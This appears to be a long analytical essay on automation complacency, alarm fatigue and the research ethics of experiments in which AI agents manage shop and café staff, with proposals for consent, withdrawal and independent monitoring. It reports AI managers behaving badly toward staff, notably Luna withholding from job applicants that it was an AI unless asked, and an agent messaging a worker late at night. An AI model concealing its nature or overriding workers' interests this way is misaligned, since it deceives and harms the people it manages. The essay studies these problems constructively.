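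*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted off centre. Usually the software detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

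The software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some people and 9 of the 16 for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

In the first ten minutes, people did about equally well with constant and alternating software. After that, those with alternating software did significantly better, and by the fifth block they were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults the software missed. The averages usually cited for the 1993 paper are about 82 per cent with alternating software and 33 per cent with constant software. Whether the constant software was good or poor made no significant difference. People seem to have stopped watching because the software was predictable, even when it performed poorly.

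For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the software off to simulate a complete breakdown. People who had used constant software began to catch more faults, but they never caught up with the others.

These experiments were small, and a fault occurred roughly every 40 seconds, so we can infer little from the size of the difference about a café where the agent makes one bad order a day. But participants became complacent within a few hours despite an explicit warning, so an employer shouldn't expect a warning in a handbook to prevent complacency.

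### Complacency needs a second task

When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught faults very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the software's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, likewise concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

The likely reason is that each glance at the gauges takes attention away from the joystick. Unlike someone with no other task, a busy person has to decide where to look, and may leave the gauges to software that seems to behave the same way every time. Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that "complacency" often seems the natural explanation when people are really making more complex decisions under uncertainty. A busy person who checks less may be making a reasonable guess about where her attention is most useful.

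That can't be the whole explanation, because the people with constant software did no better with the joystick or the fuel, despite any attention they saved on the gauges.

Reducing the load seems to help people notice faults. In another experiment in the 1992 report, software sometimes took over the joystick or the fuel. People then responded faster to faults on the gauges, and perhaps more accurately, although the benefit faded with practice.

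Most frontline workers have more than one task. A barista may miss a strange order while she is steaming milk and taking a payment, even if she would notice it with her full attention.

### Why erratic instructions are still a bad idea

The gauge experiments varied only how often the software failed, so they don't show that every kind of unpredictability in an agent keeps its staff alert. The correct response was always to press a key if a pointer was off centre and the software hadn't reacted. In the refund example, the correct response changes about twice a day, which takes up the assistant's attention and deprives her of the stable sense of what is normal that she needs to spot a fault. Nothing in these experiments suggests that such changes would make her more alert.

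Unreliable software is a poor way to keep people alert. On the averages usually cited, software that steadily catches 14 of 16 faults misses 12.5 per cent, and the person misses two-thirds of those, so about 8 per cent of all faults get through. The alternating software misses more than twice as many, but the person is more alert, so only about 5 per cent get through. Software that caught 96 per cent of faults would let only 4 per cent through even if the person never looked. The employer would therefore do better to improve the software, although it would then need some other way to keep people ready for a complete breakdown.

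One way to keep workers able to catch failures is to give them the task back from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, a computer simulation study, treats the benefit of intermittently returning control to the operator as well established. At the café, the staff could draw up the bread order themselves every Tuesday. This would maintain their sense of what a normal order looks like without anyone having to deal with a deliberately bad one.

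### Wrong instructions and missing ones

A system can fail by giving a wrong instruction or by giving none when one is needed. The order to use the sour chicken was a wrong instruction, while on the days when Mona ordered no bread, the needed instruction was missing. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate missing advice with complacency and wrong advice with automation bias, or over-trust in software. Automation bias may have affected Brooke Levitt, the nurse with the order for 39 pills.

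The psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues compared these failures in simulated flight, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The instruments were accurate throughout, and volunteers who had only the instruments missed 3 per cent of the events they were supposed to notice. Volunteers who also had an automated aid did far worse on the same events when the aid failed to alert them, and worse still when it gave them false information.

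This is worrying for frontline workers because they receive instructions all day, and a wrong one gives them something definite to do. If the agent doesn't mention the bread, somebody will eventually notice the empty shelf and ask, but a worker who is wrongly told that the chicken is good until Friday has an answer before she thinks to check.

### When an aid is worse than none

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) combined results from 20 studies of software that tells people whether something is wrong. When the software was less than about 70 per cent reliable, people did worse with it than without it. Reliability also mattered more when people had a heavy workload, presumably because they then depended on the software so they could keep up with their other tasks.

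*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* notes that people may keep depending on an aid even after its reliability falls below about 75 per cent. In principle, they could ignore a bad aid and do no worse than before. But suppose a café worker can spot 80 per cent of spoiled ingredients by herself, and the café gives her an app that spots 60 per cent. If she stops checking during the lunch rush because she has the app, the café will catch fewer than before.

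The 70 per cent figure is an average for warning and diagnostic systems, so it isn't a pass mark for an agent that runs a shop. An agent can also get 98 per cent of its instructions right overall and still get half of its bread orders wrong. Staff might be better off without its help on bread, but an overall accuracy figure would not show this.

The kind of error the software makes also matters, because missed faults can harm a worker's other tasks and false alarms can delay her response to a real one. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) gave people flying simulated drones alerts that were 60 per cent reliable. When the alerts tended to miss faults, people looked less at the ground they were supposed to be searching, probably because they were checking the aircraft themselves. When the alerts tended to be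 false, people were slower to look at the aircraft after an alert.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospitals have the second problem on a large scale. People who hear many false or unimportant alarms tend to respond to them slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units for 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million, most of them silent. The audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 per cent to be false.

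Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed nurses at work. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This would be expected if nurses learn from experience that most alarms need no action. But the study was observational, and a hectic shift could produce both more alarms and slower responses.

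Alarm fatigue also played a part before Levitt received her order. In Robert Wachter's account, the computer showed both the doctor and the pharmacist a warning that the dose was too high. That warning was the one check that might have stopped the order, but both dismissed it, as they did many others, because they saw such warnings too often to take them seriously.

An AI agent that messages staff about everything can also make them slower to notice a serious problem. If a barista gets 30 messages a shift and 28 are about napkins or restocking, she may not open the one about a product recall until her break. The employer should count how many of the agent's messages required someone to act, and cut the rest or send them as a daily summary.

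### Checking the work of an "AI employee"

In the preliminary draft *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label could make people check less carefully. They gave 813 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. They told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a human employee called Alex.

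Across all the managers, the AI employee label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. It had an effect only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts, about 23 per cent of those surveyed. It lowered their accuracy score from 0.44 to about 0.37, a fall of 16 per cent. The score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged items that were errors.

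Krass explains in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for an MIT research group, that the effect was limited to this subgroup. But Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, and BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) present it as general. If the subgroup made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it had only about 190 managers, or about 60 per label, so the result needs to be replicated.

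The descriptions also differed in familiarity, as well as in label. Managers had only "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people may check a new tool more carefully than a familiar one. But the human Alex had also been there for six months and did not produce the same drop, which suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain it.

Managers in the subgroup also shifted about 9 percentage points of the responsibility for the documents away from themselves, mostly to the AI. They asked for a further review more often, about 72 per cent of the time instead of 50, despite a penalty for unnecessary requests. Asking for another review is sensible if you know you have checked less carefully, but it becomes dangerous if the next reviewer assumes that you checked properly.

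These managers were reviewing an AI's work before approving it, so the result applies more directly to the people at Andon Labs who review Luna's work than to the shop staff who take instructions from Luna.

### When stepping in helped at Alibaba

In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger experiment, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 of their chats on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly gave 302 of the workers an AI agent that could handle some standard enquiries. These workers monitored the agent's chats, could take them over at any time, and answered all other customers themselves. Separate software also monitored the agent and alerted the worker when it detected a problem.

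The agent shortened the chats it was eligible for by about 17 per cent, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. The agent handled only 11,069 chats, so the much larger total can make it seem that there is more evidence about supervising it than there is. The researchers matched each of these chats with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of its chats | Chat length | Change in customer rating |
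|---|---|---|---|
| Software called the worker about a technical problem | 44% | 19% longer | no significant change |
| Software called the worker about an upset customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |
| Worker took over without a call | 12% | 10% longer | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 65% shorter | 0.86 lower |

Workers could repair a technical failure, although this took them longer than handling the chat from the start. They were much less successful once the customer was upset. In those cases, workers tended to be called in late, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to contact Taobao again about the same issue. Workers who took over on their own initiative did so earlier and got better results.

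Wang and colleagues' conclusion that early intervention matters is plausible, but workers chose which chats to take over and may have chosen ones they could rescue. The matching can't fully correct for that, since an upset customer at the end of a long chat may have had a harder problem to begin with.

In the chats with upset customers, workers also replied more slowly and sent fewer messages. The researchers suggest that the workers saw little hope of recovery. Pay may have contributed too, since workers received the same piece rate for an eligible chat whether they or the agent finished it. Taking one over meant extra work for no extra money. Workers on Taobao were also busy, averaging about three open chats at once. Only about one in five escalations came from workers stepping in before the software called for them.

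When the agent handled some of the chats, workers in the experiment switched away less often from the ones they answered themselves, and customers rated those chats slightly higher. The agent therefore seems to have freed workers' attention for their remaining chats, even though they also had to supervise it.

### Supervising agents, and taking orders from them

Supervising an AI agent can be demanding even for someone with no other work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their August position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that this supervision wears down the abilities it requires. A supervisor has to pursue her own goal, approve the agent's requests, follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and foresee their side effects. After enough requests, she may approve them without reading, which they call approval fatigue. Over time, she may also lose the skills she would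 need to take over and her understanding of what the system is doing. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating supervisors, and training people to recognise fatigue.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reviews other people's research and reports no new experiment. It acknowledges that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that could work alone for long periods. It also offers the useful principle that checking something must take less effort than accepting it uncritically. A barista who can see the fridge's overnight temperature beside the agent's message is more likely to check the message than one who has to find the log in another app.

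In most of these studies, checking the system was part of the person's job. Nurses who answer alarms are closer to workers who follow a machine's instructions, since an alarm is a signal to go and look. Lee and colleagues interviewed five workers about software whose output they followed by default. These workers best fit the description of frontline staff, but the interviews did not measure how many errors they caught.

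Such workers may be better than supervisors at catching some faults and worse at catching others. A barista who has to slice the chicken will probably notice if it smells bad, however much she trusts the agent, whereas a supervisor must decide to check. She is therefore less likely to become complacent about faults she encounters in doing the task. She may do worse with faults she would have to look for, such as a wrong quantity or an old use-by date, because she is focused on finishing the task and her manager judges her by whether she does.

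### What a silent worker tells you

If nobody at the café presses the hold button for a week, the manager can't tell from that alone whether the staff are satisfied with the agent. They may be, but they may also have stopped checking, been too busy to check, or noticed something odd and forgotten it when the next customer arrived. Some may be afraid to speak up.

A manager can learn something when a worker suddenly stops placing holds. Suppose the worker doubts 60 per cent of faulty instructions and 3 per cent of sound ones, and gets 250 instructions a week, 5 of them faulty. She will normally place about ten holds a week. If the agent improved until every instruction was sound, she would still place seven or eight by mistake, and the chance of her placing none would be about 1 in 2,000. A week without holds therefore suggests that she is checking or reporting differently, but the manager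 can't tell why from this alone.

Her other work may not show the reason either, since the people who missed most of the gauge faults handled the joystick and the fuel as well as everyone else. A quieter shift wouldn't separate complacency from overload, because people with only one task caught faults well in both conditions. The manager could ask her at the end of the shift what she didn't have time to check. An overloaded worker can probably answer that, while a complacent one may not realise she missed anything. Taking a task or two off her during the lunch rush should help in either case, even if her answer doesn't identify the cause.

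## Are staff in such an experiment employees, research participants or instruments?

A manager who asks a barista what she had no time to check is using her as a witness. An automated operations experiment, a trial of how software performs when it runs a real workplace, also uses staff in three other ways. They do physical work that the software can't, such as steaming milk or unpacking a delivery. They supply data, such as clock-in times and messages. The software also makes decisions about them, such as which shifts they work and what to do when they are late.

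Staff who supply only hands and data are instruments, while those whose judgement can change the experiment's course are observers of harm.

A barista at the Stockholm café could fill all four roles within a day. She makes sandwiches from whatever the agent, Mona, has ordered, and her Slack messages go into a record that researchers read. Mona wakes her with a message at eleven at night. In the morning, the barista warns that the eggs will explode in the oven.

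Suppose the experiment treats the worker only as a source of labour and data. The log shows that she answered the night message in four minutes, but not that she then lay awake for an hour. If she works more slowly the next day, the log shows only her slowness, so the harm counts against her. The agent-approved month without a rest day would also look good in such a record, because somebody covered every shift.

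According to The Star, Andon Labs wrote that the dismissal in San Francisco "updated our understanding of AI" because the company hadn't been sure that current models would make such a decision. The dismissal was therefore a finding as well as a staffing decision, and producing that finding meant that someone lost a job, even if deservedly.

### What research-ethics rules require, and of whom

American research ethics rests largely on the Belmont Report of 1979. A federal commission wrote it after the public learned that government researchers had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades in order to study the disease. The report sets out three principles:

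- Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves, which in practice requires informed consent, and protecting those who can't.
- Beneficence means reducing harm as far as possible and weighing the remaining risk against the likely benefit.
- Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers don't pick people merely because they are easy to get.

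The principle of justice is hard to satisfy in an AI-run shop because people who need a retail job bear the risk, while much of the benefit goes to the company and to other businesses that want to use agents.

Federal regulations known as the Common Rule put these principles into practice. They define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains and uses information about her by intervening or interacting with her, or uses her identifiable private information. Changing her surroundings for research purposes counts as intervening.

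Andon Labs' staff would probably meet this definition. The company put an AI in charge of them to learn how AI managers behave, and it publishes what it learns. The company could argue that it is studying the AI and that information about staff is incidental. That argument is plausible for the egg orders, but less so for a published account of one worker's 17 late arrivals.

However, the Common Rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts or supports. Separate federal rules cover tests of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who pays for them. Maryland applies the federal standards to all human research in the state, and California's consent law covers medical experiments. A company that pays for its own shop in San Francisco probably falls outside all of these rules.

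Facebook was in a similar position when it altered the emotional content of about 689,000 users' feeds in 2012. The journal that published the results later expressed concern about consent, but noted that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Swedish law on ethical review applies with or without public funding, but only to certain kinds of scientific research, and it isn't clear that running a café would qualify.

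### When is a health worker a participant?

The medical studies that most resemble these experiments are cluster randomised trials, which assign whole groups, such as hospital wards, to different treatments. They often change what staff do and then measure what happens to patients, so researchers can easily forget that they are experimenting on the staff. Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials*, offer a test. A person is a participant if researchers do any of the following:

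- intend her to receive the treatment or the alternative they compare it with
- directly manipulate her environment as part of the trial
- interact with her to collect data about her
- obtain identifiable private information about her for that purpose.

If a trial teaches nurses a new way to wash their hands, the nurses are participants even if the researchers count only patients' infections. The patients may not be participants, on the reasoning that a nurse in the trial still owes her loyalty to them and will act in their interests. A café's customers have the same protection only if the barista is free to refuse to serve them something bad.

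Shop staff under an AI manager would probably meet all four criteria, although the Statement covers health research and doesn't bind a retailer. If it did, Weijer and colleagues would require the staff's consent unless an ethics committee waived it. The researchers would have to discuss risks to the staff's careers, such as the chance that the study reveals incompetence, and keep data about staff performance within the research team. A manager couldn't consent for them. The Statement names employees among those who may feel pressured to take part, and suggests that their leaders should not attend the consent discussion or learn who refused. Andon Labs couldn't follow that advice as written, because it both employs and studies the staff.

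A committee may waive consent if the research isn't feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life. It may do so, for instance, when researchers give a treatment to a whole team and no individual can meaningfully refuse it. This is practical, but it makes staff who are less able to refuse easier to enrol without their consent, and it leaves the limit on risk as their only protection.

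*Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* compares 14 sets of national and international rules, all of which include these two conditions. An experiment in a shop with three employees would fail the first, since somebody could ask all three for consent in an afternoon.

*Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials* notes that health workers are often the real participants when a trial trains them, but that researchers rarely identify them as such. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts with the old method and switches to the new one at a random time. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reviewed such trials and found that statements about consent rarely concerned health-care providers.

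The Ottawa Statement is under revision, and the update was still forthcoming in January 2026. In *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025) examined 53 publications that engaged with the Statement and identified 24 gaps, three of them about who counts as a participant. Some critics want a wider test for deciding this. *The ethics of cluster randomized trials requires further evaluation* argues that patients may also be subjects if a trial affects them indirectly.

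Others think the Statement asks too much. *Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* considers programmes that every site will receive anyway, though not all at once. It finds little wrong with choosing the order at random, and points out that researchers may be unable to justify a programme they didn't choose. That is a good defence for an academic who evaluates a hospital's new software, but not for Andon Labs, which chose the AI manager and designed the experiment.

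### Trainee doctors' hours

In 2011 the body that accredits American medical training limited first-year trainees to 16-hour shifts. Two trials then tested looser rules. FIRST randomised 117 surgical training programmes in 2014, and iCOMPARE randomised 63 programmes in internal medicine in 2015. Programmes assigned to the looser rules could schedule shifts of 28 hours or more, as long as trainees averaged no more than 80 hours a week.

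Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the American Medical Student Association asked federal regulators to investigate. They argued that long shifts expose trainees to car crashes, needle injuries and depression, and that the researchers hadn't obtained trainees' consent. A trainee who objected could hardly leave, because doctors must complete a programme to practise and can't easily switch to another. Northwestern University's review office had decided that FIRST wasn't research on human subjects, while iCOMPARE had a waiver of consent.

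Defenders of the trials, such as the physician Lisa Rosenbaum, replied that the accrediting body had imposed the 16-hour limit on everyone without a trial. Shorter shifts also mean more handovers between doctors, which can cause mistakes, so nobody knew which rule was safer.

In FIRST, about 9 per cent of patients died or had serious complications under either rule. Trainees with flexible hours reported less harm to continuity of care but more to their personal lives. In iCOMPARE, first-year trainees in flexible programmes were less satisfied with their education than those in standard programmes, while directors of flexible programmes were more satisfied than directors of standard ones. Researchers who surveyed only the directors would have missed the trainees' lower satisfaction.

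The uncertainty about patients justified running a trial, but the trainees were still participants in it. They plainly met the Ottawa test, since the trial changed their hours. It is harder to decide whether a waiver of consent was acceptable, because that depends on whose daily life is the standard for minimal risk. A 28-hour shift is a minimal risk compared with how earlier trainees lived, but not compared with how most people live.

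### The Michigan checklist

Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led a project in which more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan adopted a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, with simple steps such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin. Except in an emergency, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. The study had no control group, so the checklist may not account for the whole drop.

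In 2007, after a complaint, the federal Office for Human Research Protections ruled that the project was research on human subjects and that Johns Hopkins had wrongly exempted it from full ethical review. The researchers stopped collecting data. The office had a reasonable case, because the researchers had planned a change in care, measured its effects and published the results for other hospitals to use.

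Critics, including the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande, objected that the ruling obstructed life-saving work. A hospital could lawfully have introduced the same checklist without measuring anything. In early 2008 the office said that Michigan's hospitals could continue, and that the original study would probably have qualified for a quick review and a waiver of consent.

The staff also had something at stake, since a doctor might not want a record of how often nurses had to stop him. But the risk was small, and the nurses gained authority to act on what they saw. A proportionate review could have confirmed both points without interrupting the project. The case therefore strongly supports quick reviews of low-risk studies, but only weakly supports having no review when the people under study can lose their jobs.

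### Experiments on platform workers

Online labour platforms run a different kind of experiment, on freelancers who may never meet anyone from the company. In *The Experimental Hand*, Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran (2023) followed one of the world's largest platforms over time and identified three periods, in which experimentation was explicit, then concealed, then unbounded. According to a summary by Gaskell, the platform at first experimented only on workers who had opted in, later experimented on workers without their knowledge or consent, and eventually ran many experiments at once.

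Rahman and colleagues found that workers' autonomy rose at first and then fell, and that workers came to see the loss as normal. This makes the loss harder to detect, because people rarely report what seems normal. The workers also lacked the relationships with managers and colleagues that employees in conventional organisations use to protect their autonomy.

Experiments can show platforms that a new feature helps workers find jobs. Workers who know about a test may behave differently and spoil the result, and asking a million people to consent to a new button colour would be unreasonable. An article from Imperial College London that draws on the study accepts that experiments create value, and proposes industry standards and outside audits instead of a ban.

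That seems right for most tests. But a change to the rating that decides who gets work can affect whether somebody can pay their rent, and a platform that once let workers opt in has shown that it can ask for their consent. The study is qualitative and covers one platform, so it can't show how many workers lost money or how often platforms behave this way.

### Are a contract and guaranteed pay enough?

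Andon Labs has a simpler answer. It says that the people in its shop "are not at risk" because this is a controlled experiment and it formally employs them with guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection, according to blooloop. ("Controlled" presumably means supervised, since there is no comparison shop with a human manager.) Spelled out, the argument seems to be:

1. Staff chose this job freely, as they would any other.
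2. Their contracts protect them from whatever the AI gets wrong.
3. Employers may try out new ways of managing people without asking for research consent.
4. Staff therefore need no protection beyond their contracts.

Premise 3 is the most plausible. Employers constantly introduce new managers and new scheduling software, and few cafés could function if every change to the rota needed approval from an ethics committee. But an ordinary owner wants to fix a bad manager quickly, whereas a researcher may learn more by letting the failure continue. Andon Labs has intervened several times, but its staff still depend on people who have a professional interest in seeing what the agent does next.

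Premise 1 is true in the ordinary sense. Felix Carson stayed because he needed work, as most people do. Consent to research requires more, because a person should be able to refuse the research without losing something they depend on. An employee of an AI-run shop can't refuse the AI manager and keep the job.

When she learns about the experiment also matters. The man Bengt hired had to guess that Bengt was an AI. Someone who finds out after she has given notice at her old job has a much worse choice than someone who reads it in the advertisement. Besides learning that her boss is an AI, she would want to know that researchers read her messages, that they may publish an account of her conduct, and that the company may replace the model that manages her. The public accounts of the shop and the café mention neither a consent form nor an ethics review.

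Premise 2 is true of wages but not of much else. Guaranteed pay doesn't give a barista back her sleep or her day off, and it presumably ends when she loses her job. It also doesn't cover the gig workers Luna used to build the shop, including painters it found on Yelp. They had none of the formal employees' security.

Surveillance weakens the premise further. Many shops have cameras to deter theft, and many employers can read work messages, but in an experiment more people see this material, and they also use it for research. In a hospital trial that followed the Ottawa Statement, a nurse could tell a researcher that she was struggling without her manager finding out, whereas at Andon Labs the researcher would also be her employer.

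The largest gap is in the right to withdraw. Under the Common Rule, researchers must normally tell participants that they can stop at any time without penalty. A patient who leaves a drug trial returns to ordinary care, but a shop assistant at Andon Market can withdraw only by quitting her job. If she earns $900 a week and needs six weeks to find another job, withdrawing costs her $5,400.

The contract is still valuable, and many retail workers would like one as good. It makes the staff employees with enforceable rights, but they are also research participants. The company doesn't expect the protection to last. It has said that humans won't be able to stay in the loop and that "such guarantees will be intractable". Even if the contract makes this experiment acceptable, it doesn't make it acceptable for AI managers to operate without such contracts in the future.

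### Would more workers be worse off without the experiment?

The best reply to these objections is that companies will put AI agents in charge of people anyway. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs guessed AI might completely replace a company like Walmart in two years and health care in five. If he is even roughly right, it is better for a few employees with guaranteed pay to discover an agent's faults than for thousands to discover them without that guarantee.

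The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) argues more generally that it can be more ethical to run an experiment without consent than to follow intuition and impose a single policy on everyone. People tend to see risk and unequal power in the experiment but not in the untested policy, a tendency she calls the A/B illusion.

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested for this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, which resembled the Michigan project, a hospital director could print safety precautions on doctors' badges, hang them on a poster, or randomly assign patients to rooms with one or the other and compare infections. People often approved of giving everyone the badge or everyone the poster, but objected to the experiment comparing them.

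Education and scientific literacy explained almost none of the differences between participants, according to slides from Duke Clinical Research Institute (2019). Lack of consent and a dislike of experiments themselves both seemed to contribute, but no single explanation dominated. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Patrick Heck suggested another explanation, that people feel safer if they imagine the hospital's director already knows what works.

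Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that the original analysis had a statistical problem, and that the aversion disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested once they corrected it. For example, suppose half the participants rate the badge 5 and the poster 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everyone rates the experiment as low as the policy they like less, the experiment averages 1, even though nobody dislikes experiments as such.

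The original team reanalysed the data and replied that experiment aversion was persistent, though not universal. Mazar and colleagues later concluded that it was neither generalisable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, pointed out that Mazar and colleagues had reproduced the effect in their direct replication and had changed the scenarios in several ways in their other six studies. The effect therefore seems real in some cases, but nobody has established how common it is.

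Even a strong effect would do little to answer a worker's objection to having an AI boss. The studies concern policies that people find acceptable on their own. The Psychologist notes that an experiment can be plainly wrong, for example if it withholds a proven cancer treatment from some patients. An employee who finds an AI manager "nauseating" objects to the policy itself, so she isn't under the A/B illusion. Even if testing a policy is better than imposing it untested, that doesn't excuse a company from asking three employees for consent.

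The benefit to other workers also depends on whether anyone records the harm. Suppose an AI manager seriously harms one worker in ten, and a chain plans to use it in fifty cafés with five staff each. Without a trial, the manager would harm about 25 people. In a trial at one café, the chance that it harms at least one of the five staff is 41 per cent. If researchers notice only half of such harms, because they look at logs and don't ask the staff, the chance that the trial reveals the problem falls to 23 per cent. If the trial misses the problem, the chain will probably open the other 49 cafés believing that the manager is safe.

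## How can an experiment be designed so that its staff can report and stop harm?

Medical researchers have worked for decades on how to detect harm to trial participants, and many of their methods would work in a shop. Suppose a company plans a three-month experiment in which an AI agent runs a small gift shop, and hires four people to work there. A human manager runs the shop for the first two weeks and the last week, so that the company can compare those weeks with the agent's ten.

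The company should write its plan, or protocol, before it hires anyone. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that the protocol of a randomised medical trial should cover, including how the researchers will define harm, when they will stop the trial, and whether they will compensate anyone who is harmed. It leaves those decisions to the researchers. The owners of a shop with four staff face most of the same questions, even though the shop isn't a randomised trial.

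| Element | In the shop | Already standard in clinical or field trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The job advert says that an AI agent will be the manager | Informing people before they consent is standard; doing it in the advert is a proposal |
| Consent | Someone outside the company asks for it after the job offer, which stands either way | Consent is standard; a job that survives refusal is a proposal |
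| Withdrawal | The worker moves to ordinary duties under a human manager, at the same pay | The right to withdraw is standard; keeping the job and the pay is a proposal |
| Independent monitor | Someone with no stake in the result reviews harm weekly and can suspend the agent | Independent review is standard; the power to suspend is a proposal |
| Stopping rules | The protocol fixes them before the shop opens | Yes |
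| Harm to staff | The company reports it separately from profit | Yes, for harm to participants |
| Cognitive load | Staff fill in the same short questionnaire after the same shift each week | Fixed assessment times are standard; this use is a proposal |
| Pauses | The company publishes every pause as a result | No, a proposal |
| Missed faults | An auditor searches the logs separately, and a statistician compares the two lists | Standard in epidemiology; a proposal for automated instructions |
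| Planted faults | Staff agree beforehand to no more than one a week | Standard in airport baggage screening; a proposal for shops |
| The agent's own choices | A copy of the agent shows what it would have done | No, a proposal |

### Joining, refusing and leaving

The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna sometimes did not tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna called this "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it might confuse candidates and put good ones off. But applicants who would be put off have a strong interest in knowing, and one sentence in the advert is enough to tell them. Before making an offer, the company can explain who will read staff messages, what the cameras record, what the company may publish and how to pause the agent.

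The company should also report how many applicants drop out at this point. A chain that adopted the agent would have the same trouble hiring, and the people who stay may be unusually tolerant of an AI boss.

After the job offer, someone from outside the company asks each new employee whether she agrees to take instructions from the agent and, as a separate question, whether researchers may use her messages and questionnaires. If she doesn't agree to work under the agent, she works under the human manager. If all four employees refuse, the trial doesn't happen, and the company has to be willing to accept that.

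She can leave the trial later on the same terms. This requires a human manager throughout, but having one on call for ten hours a week at $40 an hour would cost only $4,000 over the agent's ten weeks. The same manager can respond to pauses.

Researchers also need to decide what to do about people who withdraw. If the unhappiest worker leaves the trial in week four and the company averages the scores of the other three, satisfaction appears to rise. Hróbjartsson and colleagues ask researchers to list the data they will still collect from people who stop the treatment. In the shop, researchers could collect this data through one optional conversation with the worker about why she left.

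### How a data monitoring committee works

In many drug trials, the researchers don't know which patients received the new drug, so they can't tell whether those patients are doing worse, but a data monitoring committee can. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the American drug and device regulator, describes how these committees work. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), a company blog post, still called the guidance a draft in July 2026.

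The company responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, usually appoints the members. Most are experts in trials or in the relevant field of medicine, and one should be a statistician. They should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee, and no other role in the trial. A written charter sets out when they will meet, what data they will see and what they can recommend.

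During the trial, a separate statistician compares the groups at planned intervals. The committee can discuss recruitment or missing data with the sponsor in an open session. It discusses the comparison only with that statistician, in a closed session, because people who know the early results might run the trial differently. It then usually recommends carrying on, but it can recommend changes, a temporary halt or an early end. The sponsor makes the final decision.

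An advisory group to America's National Heart Institute proposed such committees in 1967, reasoning that people closely involved in a trial can't be fully objective about its early results. The same applies to AI-run shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) quotes Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs as saying that it is "fine" if parts of an automated organisation don't work, because the failures provide information. That attitude is sensible for a bad candle order, but someone who holds it shouldn't be the only judge of whether a failure has hurt an employee.

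The FDA strongly recommends a monitoring committee when participants risk death or serious illness. A committee may be impractical for short trials, and an independent monitor can do the job faster. The shop could appoint someone such as a retired labour inspector, who can consult a statistician. The company should pay the whole fee in advance, so that the monitor loses no money by ending the trial early.

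The monitor talks privately with each worker every week. With only four staff, the company could often guess who had complained, so the monitor should ask a worker before passing on anything that might identify her.

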